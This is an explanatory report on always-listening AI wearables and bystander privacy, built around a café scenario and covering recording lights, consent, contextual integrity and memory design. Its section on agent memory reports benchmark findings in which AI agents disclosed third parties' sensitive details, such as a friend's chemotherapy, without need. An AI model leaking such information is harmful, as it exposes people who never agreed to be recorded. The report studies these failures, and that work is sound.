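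| Pennsylvania House bill | Recording indicators; no biometric identification of nonusers | Approved in committee in October 2026 |

### What a recording light can tell people

Without a legal requirement, bystanders depend on whatever signal the maker chooses. A small white light on the frame of Meta's glasses flashes when the wearer takes a photo or video for their gallery. The wearer can't switch it off, and on second-generation models the camera stops working if something covers the light. Meta told WIRED that the light makes it "unequivocally clear" that the glasses are capturing something.

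It is doubtful that bystanders will notice a recording light even when it works. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested the lights beside laptop webcams, which are in front of the user and close by. While people worked on the computer, 45% noticed the light. When they sat in front of the computer but worked on paper, only 5% did. The results may differ for glasses, because people may look more often at a face than at the edge of a screen. But the strangers in the café have no reason to look at Ana, and her wristband may be under her sleeve.

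European regulators raised the same doubt when Meta, then called Facebook, launched its first camera glasses in 2021. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had seen no thorough field tests of whether the small light gave people effective notice. The commission and Italy's regulator asked the company to demonstrate that the light worked.

Wearers can also disable or cover the light. Consumer Reports cited people who offered to disable it on Meta's glasses for as little as $60, and the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee found stickers for sale that cover it. In July 2026 Meta announced measures to detect tampering, and it says it removes advertisements for such services. Tampering also makes intact lights less useful, because bystanders can't rely on a dark light to mean that the glasses are off.

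Even a light that everyone notices can show only that a microphone or camera is on. It can't show whether the device will keep a transcript, a summary or nothing, who will be able to read what it keeps, or whether the agent will extract a fact about Dev and store it for years. A device that listens all day would also have to keep its light on all day, so people would probably stop noticing it. In a café where ten people wear wristbands with green lights on, the lights don't show whose device is following which conversation.

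An indicator light can also weaken a bystander's legal position, because a court may find that people who see it and keep talking have consented or no longer expect privacy. A rule that requires indicators should state whether noticing one counts as consent. SB 1130 avoided part of this problem by requiring "explicit consent" in private areas, regardless of the light.

### Deliberate friction

In *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions* (2024), Zahra Takhshid, a law professor at the University of Denver, accepts the link between notice and consent. She wants regulators to require "privacy frictions" in wearables that record sound or images. These are noticeable steps that interrupt the smooth use of a device, so that a reasonable person exposed to it realizes what is happening and has a chance to refuse. She cites the 2009 shutter-sound bill as one precedent.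 She does not prescribe one method, because a signal that suits glasses might not suit a pendant, and what counts as reasonable notice will change over time.

A bystander who notices the friction and does not object would be presumed to consent. Takhshid compares this to the terms sealed inside a software box. Some courts have held that customers accept such terms if they knew about them and had a reasonable chance to return the product. In her view this gives bystanders some protection without stopping the industry from growing.

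Takhshid acknowledges several objections. Contract scholars have called the consent in the software cases a fiction. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure may be the "least successful regulatory technique in American law". Frictions also make products less pleasant to use, and makers have so far added as few as they can. Takhshid cites cookie banners as a friction that people have come to accept, but they support the critics at least as well, since most people click them away to reach the page.

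Takhshid answers the charge of fiction by saying that a bystander can still object. That works best for Carla, who knows Ana and can ask her to turn the device off. The barista could object only by challenging a customer during a shift, so the barista's silence is poor evidence of agreement. The proposal doesn't cover the strangers, because Takhshid limits it to people the device directly interacts with or seeks information about, and excludes those who just happen to be nearby. Her reason is practical, since a device cannot negotiate with a whole room, but the limit leaves out the people least able to protect themselves.

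Frictions also work better for a single recording than for continuous listening. Apple's chime for Live Rewind is a friction in Takhshid's sense because it interrupts the wearer at the moment of capture. An agent that listens all morning has no single moment of capture. If it chimed for every sentence, Ana would stop wearing it. If it chimed only when she switched it on, Ben would hear it, but Carla, who joined the table later, would not.

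## How should an agent treat people who have not agreed?

In most US states, Ana's agent may lawfully write down what Carla tells her, and American wiretap law gives Dev no say over the note about chemotherapy. How an agent should behave also depends on what the people nearby would accept and how much usefulness a wearer should give up for them.

### What wearers and bystanders want

The most careful comparison of wearers and bystanders is a study of camera glasses, *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 232 current or potential wearers in China and 293 people who answered as bystanders. Both groups rated the same six scenes, including a street, a hospital and a gym, on seven-point scales. On average, wearers found recording reasonable in every scene, though only barely among strangers at the gym (4.2). Bystanders worried more about the recording (5.1) than wearers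 worried on their behalf (4.6).

Wearers and bystanders differed most over control. Bystanders wanted wearers to ask before recording and to limit sharing, and wearers were significantly less willing to do either. The two groups did not differ significantly overall on notifying people or deleting recordings automatically, so those measures may be easier to agree on. Wearers who knew the glasses well were less concerned about bystanders, but bystanders were worried however much they knew. If familiarity makes wearers less concerned, the disagreement will grow as the devices spread. However, most participants had university degrees, and all of them were guessing how they would react to imagined scenes.

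The best study of always-listening audio devices predates the current products. In *Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019), 178 Americans listened to a two-minute recording of a real conversation in someone's home. They imagined that they were one of the speakers and that an always-listening assistant had heard everything. They suggested services the assistant could offer, then said whether they would let it use the conversation for each one. They refused for 47% of the services, allowed part of the conversation for 25% and allowed all of it for 28%. Three in ten participants refused to let the assistant use the conversation for any service they had suggested.

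Usefulness and comfort with the service predicted these answers better than the sensitivity of the conversation did. That finding is hard to apply to bystanders, because the participants were weighing a benefit to themselves, and Carla gets no benefit from Ana's device. No participant answered as a guest of the assistant's owner.

Smaller studies suggest that people care what a device records and whether it keeps the recording. *MeMic* (Pierce and Zulfikar) describes a wearable that records only while its wearer speaks. In an online study of 168 people, this design raised significantly fewer social fears and privacy concerns than continuous recording. In a workplace survey reported in *AutoMeet* (2025), most of the 41 respondents said they would let software record their meetings if it deleted the recordings after processing and nobody reused them. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a speech-coaching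 wearable that discards audio at once, but 3 of the 12 participants still worried that it might process sensitive speech.

Owners have some concern for their guests' privacy. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) cites a survey of 116 smart-speaker users who were especially protective of recordings of other people. They wanted devices to screen out accidental recordings and conversations about medical matters.

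In November 2025 Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) had 319 Americans discuss AI glasses in small online groups and question experts. Afterwards 73% opposed glasses that always process their surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture, up from 55% before the discussions. Capture only at the wearer's command had 86% support. Participants made an exception for people with disabilities. But the questions mostly put participants in the wearer's position, and 68% thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, guided by social norms. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants in a parallel forum in India slightly preferred that governments set the rules for public spaces.

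Social norms may currently do little to make smart glasses owners tell bystanders they are recording. In *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), a survey of 103 owners by the commercial site Security.org, 4% said they always tell people nearby when they record in public and 23% said they never do.

### Should every speaker have to agree?

Requiring everyone's agreement gives Carla the most control, because she can decide what to say, or whether to stay, before the agent hears anything. The bystanders in China asked for this. Researchers who build listening assistants often take such agreement for granted. *LLAMAPIE* (2025), which describes an assistant that whispers hints into its wearer's ear, assumes that everyone in the conversation has consented. *Your Home Remembers* (2026), on a household memory assistant, calls for informed consent from all participants before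 anyone uses such a system in real homes.

That assumption is much easier to meet in a laboratory or a family than in a café, where Ana can't easily ask the strangers and the barista can't easily refuse. Under a strict reading of the rule, Ana can't use the agent there unless it reliably ignores everyone she hasn't asked.

Wang and colleagues also interviewed ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer, about twelve ways of protecting bystanders. They concluded that consent tools give bystanders power by making them do the work of defending themselves. An opt-in default removes that work. *See Me If You Can* (2026) tested a protocol that protects people in view of camera glasses unless they choose otherwise. In interviews with 18 people, bystanders called such protection essential and wearers found it limiting.

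The rule also doesn't protect Dev, who is mentioned but never speaks. Extending it to everyone mentioned would protect Dev, but by the same logic Ana would need permission to write about other people in a diary.

### Is clear notice enough?

A weaker rule, roughly the one Takhshid proposes, requires only that people know about the device and treats anyone who keeps talking as having accepted it. Giving notice takes little effort, and wearers and bystanders disagree less about notice than about consent.

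A bystander's silence is weak evidence of agreement. In the Chinese survey, between 26% and 51% of bystanders, depending on the scene, expected to ask the wearer to stop. More (52% to 80%) expected to avoid the camera, but avoiding a microphone means keeping quiet or leaving. In most scenes, only 10% to 15% would have accepted the recording. In the meeting room 35% would have, and the researchers suspect that people find it harder to object at work. If so, treating silence as agreement would produce the most apparent consent where people are least free to refuse.

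The two groups also disagreed about who should give the notice. Both liked sound alerts, but 60% of wearers liked simply telling people, compared with 35% of bystanders. Bystanders were keener than wearers on automatic messages to bystanders' phones. Their preference seems sensible, given how few owners of smart glasses say they always tell people.

### May a machine remember whatever its owner may remember?

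The comparison between a summary and a participant's own notes is also a moral argument. If Ana may remember what Carla says, software that remembers it for her should need no more permission than she does. The argument is persuasive for the lease because Carla asked Ana to remember it.

The comparison with human memory, like the one with notes, doesn't cover the strangers. It is also weaker for Carla than it looks, since some people want these devices to do what human memory can't. Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026), in *Black Mirror?*, analyzed 5,053 social media comments on the Looki L1, a wearable camera that turns daily life into a searchable archive. Some English-language commenters imagined using it as a witness against partners or friends who deny what they said. One wrote, "The amount of arguments I could win." People who comment on a gadget aren't a representative sample of the public,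 but that remark describes using recordings as evidence, and a friend's recollection doesn't work that way.

A defender could argue more narrowly that an agent may keep about as much as an attentive friend would remember, meaning the gist and the promises, and forget the rest. That is fair to Carla, but a wearer with an ordinary memory would have little reason to buy a machine that keeps only what she would have remembered anyway.

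### People with hearing or memory loss

The argument is much stronger when the wearer's memory is impaired. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-based memory assistant for people with memory loss. Dementia affected an estimated 57 million people in 2019 and is forecast to affect 153 million by 2050. In the early stages of decline, people tend to lose the details of recent conversations first, but they can still act on a detail once reminded of it. A reminder about the lease would therefore give such a person information she can still use.

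The case for continuous listening is strongest when the user has memory loss. The user could keep a notebook, or use a dictation app that never hears Carla, but Jawaid and colleagues argue that a notebook requires its owner to notice that something matters, interrupt the conversation and write it down accurately. Memory loss makes the first step harder, and a person who doesn't notice that something matters won't know when to press the app's button either.

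Even so, the people who might benefit are wary. In the team's survey of 50 people, 64% answered yes or maybe to listening based on consent, while 92% were at least slightly concerned about privacy. Ma and colleagues also found both hopes for people with dementia and worries about recording strangers without their consent in public comments.

Hearing loss is a strong reason to let software process everyone's speech, perhaps including a neighboring table's if the wearer wants to join in, but a weak reason to store any of it. A person who reads captions needs Carla's words as she speaks, and temporary captions fully meet that need. The hearing-aid exclusion in wiretap law supports the same distinction.

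A wearer's memory loss justifies storing only what people said to her, not strangers' holiday plans that the device overheard, and it doesn't entitle the maker to train on anything. A rule that relies on her to warn each new person will fail if she has trouble remembering, so the device has to warn them and ask for consent.

Mistakes also matter more for a wearer with memory loss. Ana can usually tell when a summary has confused Dev with Dev's mother, but this wearer may have nothing to check it against. The REMORA assistant is designed to answer only from stored records and to say it doesn't know when none supports an answer.

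### Where the information goes next

All three positions concern the moment of capture. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is instead about whether information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that describe each movement: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. A movement respects contextual integrity only if all five fit the norms of the setting.

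Suppose Ben mentions Dev's chemotherapy at the café. The information is about Dev's health, and it passes from one friend to another on the unspoken terms that friends are told so they can be kind about it. If the agent later prompts Ana to ask how Dev is feeling, little about this changes. If it mentions the treatment in an email to Dev's manager, the information reaches the wrong person and breaks those terms. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) uses a similar case, in which a user tells an AI system something to get health advice and the system draws on it while drafting an email to a colleague. Even if the user gave the information freely and switched the memory feature on, it has moved into a setting with different norms.

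This theory explains why most people tolerate gossip among friends but would object to a searchable note, and it protects Dev, whom consent rules do not cover. Its weakness is that somebody has to know the norms. Wang and colleagues point out that society has not yet settled the terms for devices that record everywhere, and their survey suggests that wearers and bystanders would set different terms. It is also debatable whether a company whose servers summarize the conversation counts as a recipient. If it does, telling Ana a secret within range of her device sends it to a firm that Dev's friends never had in mind, which breaks the norm before anyone reads the summary.

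### What an agent could do while people talk

The simplest restraint is for the agent to listen only when the wearer triggers it. *The Pen* (2026) describes an ear-worn assistant that people use in short sessions with a clear start and end. This suits the 86% in the American forum who wanted capture only on command. The drawback, as Jawaid and colleagues note, is that people seldom realize a detail is important when they hear it.

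In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) tested software that follows a conversation and offers its wearer hints of one to three words. Only about 12% of the 28,058 pauses in their test dialogues called for a hint. The software had to follow the conversation to find those pauses, so most of its listening produced no hint. Talukder and Haque do not address the consent of the other speakers.

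A device like MeMic is a compromise. It would miss Carla's request but catch Ana's reply, so Ana could learn to say "The lease by Friday, got it." Many people already repeat a request to confirm it.

An agent that counts voices could also ask for consent aloud whenever a new one joins in, so the question would reach Carla even though she arrived late. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how personal assistants affect other people, lists real-time consent among the proposals for people whom a microphone picks up. Others are a way to opt out and information about how long the software keeps data and whether it processes the data locally. Asking aloud would interrupt the conversation, and Carla might feel awkward refusing in front of a friend. The barista might get the question forty times a day. None of these studies measured how often people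 say no when a device asks. If Carla says no, the agent should stop listening until she leaves, because filtering out only her voice would require a voiceprint.

Dropping the strangers' conversation inconveniences Ana the least of all these measures, since she never wanted it, though she might miss a stranger's remark that her train is canceled. It is technically difficult because software still makes many mistakes about who is speaking in noisy places. *PREP* (2026) describes a text-only memory for wearable video that sorts what it stores into plain-language categories. It notes that a product could switch off a category such as other people's speech without retraining the software, but it does not test that setting. Such a filter would keep the strangers out of Ana's records, but her device would still capture their speech.

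### What it could write down

Zhu and Callison-Burch advise makers of overhearing agents to remove personally identifying information from stored data where possible and encrypt the rest. An agent could go further and leave out all names and health details.

Leaving out personal details is difficult because they are most of what makes a memory useful. When Talukder and Haque removed everything their software had stored about the wearer, the share of hints that exactly matched the right answer fell by 24.7 percentage points. Removing only what concerns other people would cause a smaller drop, but they did not test that.

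A ban on health details would also hurt the people with the best reason to use a memory aid. Jawaid and colleagues most want to preserve details such as how often to take a medicine, which a doctor may mention as the patient is leaving. The filter should therefore depend on whose health is being discussed, keeping Ana's dosage and dropping Dev's chemotherapy. That requires software to work out who "she" is in a conversation between friends, who seldom spell it out. Removing only Dev's name, as the MIT team's software would have done, is easier but hides little from the friends.

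An agent can also label what it keeps. Each REMORA record points to the passage it came from, and the assistant shows the wearer the conversation and time behind an answer. A maker could add who had agreed to the listening and what the agent may do with the record. For the café, two records might look like this:

| Field | The lease | The chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Send Carla the lease by Friday | Dev has started chemotherapy |
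| Source | Carla, speaking to Ana | Ben, speaking to Ana and Carla |
| About | Carla and Ana | Dev |
| Agreed to the device | Ana and Ben; nobody asked Carla | Ana and Ben; nobody asked Dev |
| May be used to | Remind Ana | Answer Ana when she asks about Dev |
| Expires | When Ana has sent it | After a month, unless Ana renews it |

The labels have drawbacks. A pointer to the original passage works only if the agent keeps that passage, so letting Ana check a memory means storing more of Carla's words. Storing only "Ben, café, Tuesday" would protect the speakers better but give Ana less to check. Consent labels can also mislead. If Carla says "sure, whatever" to a question she half heard, the record will make her agreement look much firmer than it was.

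### What it could do with a memory

Restraint matters most once an agent has a fact and a reason to use it. The agent could refuse to act on anything the wearer didn't hear or request, and to pass on what other people said about themselves or their friends.

An agent may lose little usefulness by acting only on request. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent for smart glasses that can send messages, shop and save notes. Four of the researchers used it in their daily lives, totaling 555 interactions over 25.8 hours, and every interaction began with the wearer speaking to it. They still found many uses for it, though its builders are probably its most forgiving users.

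Discretion about other people is harder, and current models are unreliable at it. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models protect information about people other than the user, summarizes an earlier test called CIMemories, which gave models detailed memories of invented users and then set them tasks. The models often revealed sensitive details that the task didn't require.

Memory can make an agent more useful but worse at protecting privacy. *PiSAs* (2026) tested teams of agents working for several users. With memory, the agents completed 14 to 25 percentage points more of their tasks. The rate at which they broke rules about which user may see what rose from 15–28% without memory to 36–50% with it, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Agents revealed less in messages to each other, partly because they sent fewer messages and looked things up in memory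 instead. A maker who checked only the messages would have thought privacy had improved.

Agents can also leak private information when they talk to each other. Each instance of CIMemories tests a single decision about what to disclose, whereas *Loose Lips* (2026) studies what leaks when two agents with memories talk over several turns. Suppose Carla's agent asks Ana's agent to find a date for dinner. Ana's agent rules out Tuesdays, Carla's agent asks why, and Ana's agent, trying to be helpful, reveals Dev's treatment.

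An agent that says nothing can't leak anything, so a fair test must also reward helpfulness. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives computer-using agents tasks that require them to share some information and withhold the rest. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, counts a task as successful only if the agent is helpful and discloses nothing it shouldn't. It also measures how much of the permitted information the agent shares.

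Dev would also be worse off if the agent refused to use anything other people said. If it ignored the chemotherapy, it might schedule the dinner for a treatment day. It could instead ask Ana privately whether Tuesdays are a problem, which uses the fact without telling anyone else.

Emergencies are the other exception. Some participants in the study by Tabassum and colleagues expected an always-listening assistant to call for help if it heard words like "gun", and the American forum accepted automatic recording in emergencies. Few people would want an agent to stay silent about a stranger's heart attack because the stranger hadn't consented. But if any alarming word triggered the exception, it would also apply to many ordinary conversations, such as those about television shows.

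It is also unclear who should set these limits. Only 20% of the American forum supported letting the AI assistant decide how people use the glasses in public. The question was about use in general, so the result doesn't rule out an agent that declines to repeat Dev's diagnosis. But it suggests that Ana will resent an agent that overrules her, and that she will accept the limits more easily if she can read them before she buys the device.

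### Carrying a deletion through

If Carla asks Ana to delete what she said, the deletion should cover the transcript as well as the summary, the lease task, the embeddings and any link such as "Ana knows Carla", because they all come from the same words.

Jawaid and colleagues first stored their assistant's records, embeddings and relationships in three separate databases. If a deletion failed in any one of them, the assistant could still retrieve the deleted memory. They then moved everything into a single database, so that deleting a record also deletes its embeddings, tags, relationships and the citations in past answers. They count a deletion as failed if anything derived from the record remains retrievable, which is a better standard than a confirmation message. HEAMS tests the same thing from outside, by questioning an agent before and after each request to correct or erase something.

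The maker has to rebuild the storage only once, but some problems remain after that. A summary of the whole morning mixes Carla's words with Ben's, so the agent has to rewrite it, and it may need the transcript it has just deleted to do that well. Deleting the task could also leave Carla without her lease, so a good agent would ask her which parts she minds. Changing the storage also can't retract a summary that Ana has already emailed to Ben.

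Ana also has to agree to the deletion, since the agent works for her. A maker could let bystanders send requests directly, but it would have to check that the person asking is Carla, which is difficult for a product that avoids identifying anyone.

### What AI companies tell their models

Ambient agents often run on general language models, whose developers publish rules for how the models should behave. Those rules cover users in more detail than the people near them.

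Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude acts for Anthropic, businesses that build products with it, and users. Claude should be honest and considerate toward other people in a conversation, but it doesn't represent them. The constitution lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. It also prohibits businesses from using Claude for illegal data collection against users, but that rule doesn't mention bystanders.

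The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and said that what counts as private depends partly on context. That rule would cover a request for a stranger's home address. It may not cover Ana asking what her own friend told her last week, and it probably shouldn't.

Both documents give instructions from outsiders little authority. Anthropic's treats them as information for Claude to consider, and the Model Spec did the same with instructions inside documents and other material that a model reads. Suppose Ana has told her agent to remember everything, and Carla says, "Please don't write that down." The agent then has an order from Ana and information about what Carla wants. A considerate agent might leave the remark out or ask Ana, but the rules don't require either. Denying outsiders authority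 is right in general, since otherwise anyone in the café could control Ana's agent by speaking loudly enough for it to hear. But a request to be left out is much safer to obey, because at worst it leaves a gap in Ana's notes.

Neither company's rules settle whether a model should summarize people who don't know it is listening, or how long it should keep a fact about someone who is absent. Both companies leave those decisions to the device maker, who is accountable to Ana.

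### The café under each position

The table shows what Ana's agent could keep if its maker consistently applied each position, assuming Ana has an ordinary memory.

| Person | Every speaker must agree | Clear notice is enough | Whatever Ana could remember | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Nothing until she says yes | What she says after learning about the device | The lease task and the gist of what she told Ana | The lease task, used only to deal with the lease |
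| Barista | Nothing, unless Ana asks at the counter | Ana's order, if the barista noticed the device | What the barista told Ana | What concerns Ana's order |
| Strangers | Nothing | Nothing, unless the notice reached their table | Only what Ana heard herself | Nothing |
| Dev | The note, if everyone who spoke agreed | The note | The note | The note, for Ana's own use as a friend |

The positions differ most over Carla and hardly at all over the strangers, since none gives Ana a good reason to keep the strangers' conversation. All three capture rules protect Dev poorly because they let the agent store the diagnosis without limiting what happens to it afterwards. Only contextual integrity sets such limits, so it seems best to use a capture rule for the people in the café and contextual integrity for everything the agent stores.

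On an ordinary morning, that could work as follows. When Carla sits down, the agent notices a new voice and asks whether it may take notes. If she says no, it stops until she leaves, and Ana can add the lease to her list afterwards. If she says yes, it keeps the task and a short summary without her exact words, and it deletes the task once Ana has sent the lease. It stores nothing from the strangers. It doesn't interrupt the barista to ask permission, so it keeps nothing the barista says unless Ana repeats it, as she might with a good tip about a video game. The note about Dev is for Ana alone. The agent never puts it in a message or gives it to another agent, and the note expires after a month unless Ana renews it.

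The main drawbacks for Ana are the interruption and the lost detail. She also couldn't use the record to prove what Carla said. Carla probably wouldn't mind that, but some buyers would regret it.

If Ana has early dementia, the agent should keep more of what Carla tells her, for longer and with its source, because Ana can't fill in what it leaves out. When it asks for Carla's consent, it should also explain why, if Ana is comfortable with that, since a friend who might refuse a gadget would often agree to a memory aid. The strangers should get the same protection as before. The agent could keep Dev's note longer, so that Ana doesn't have to hear the news as if for the first time every month, but it should still share the note with nobody else.
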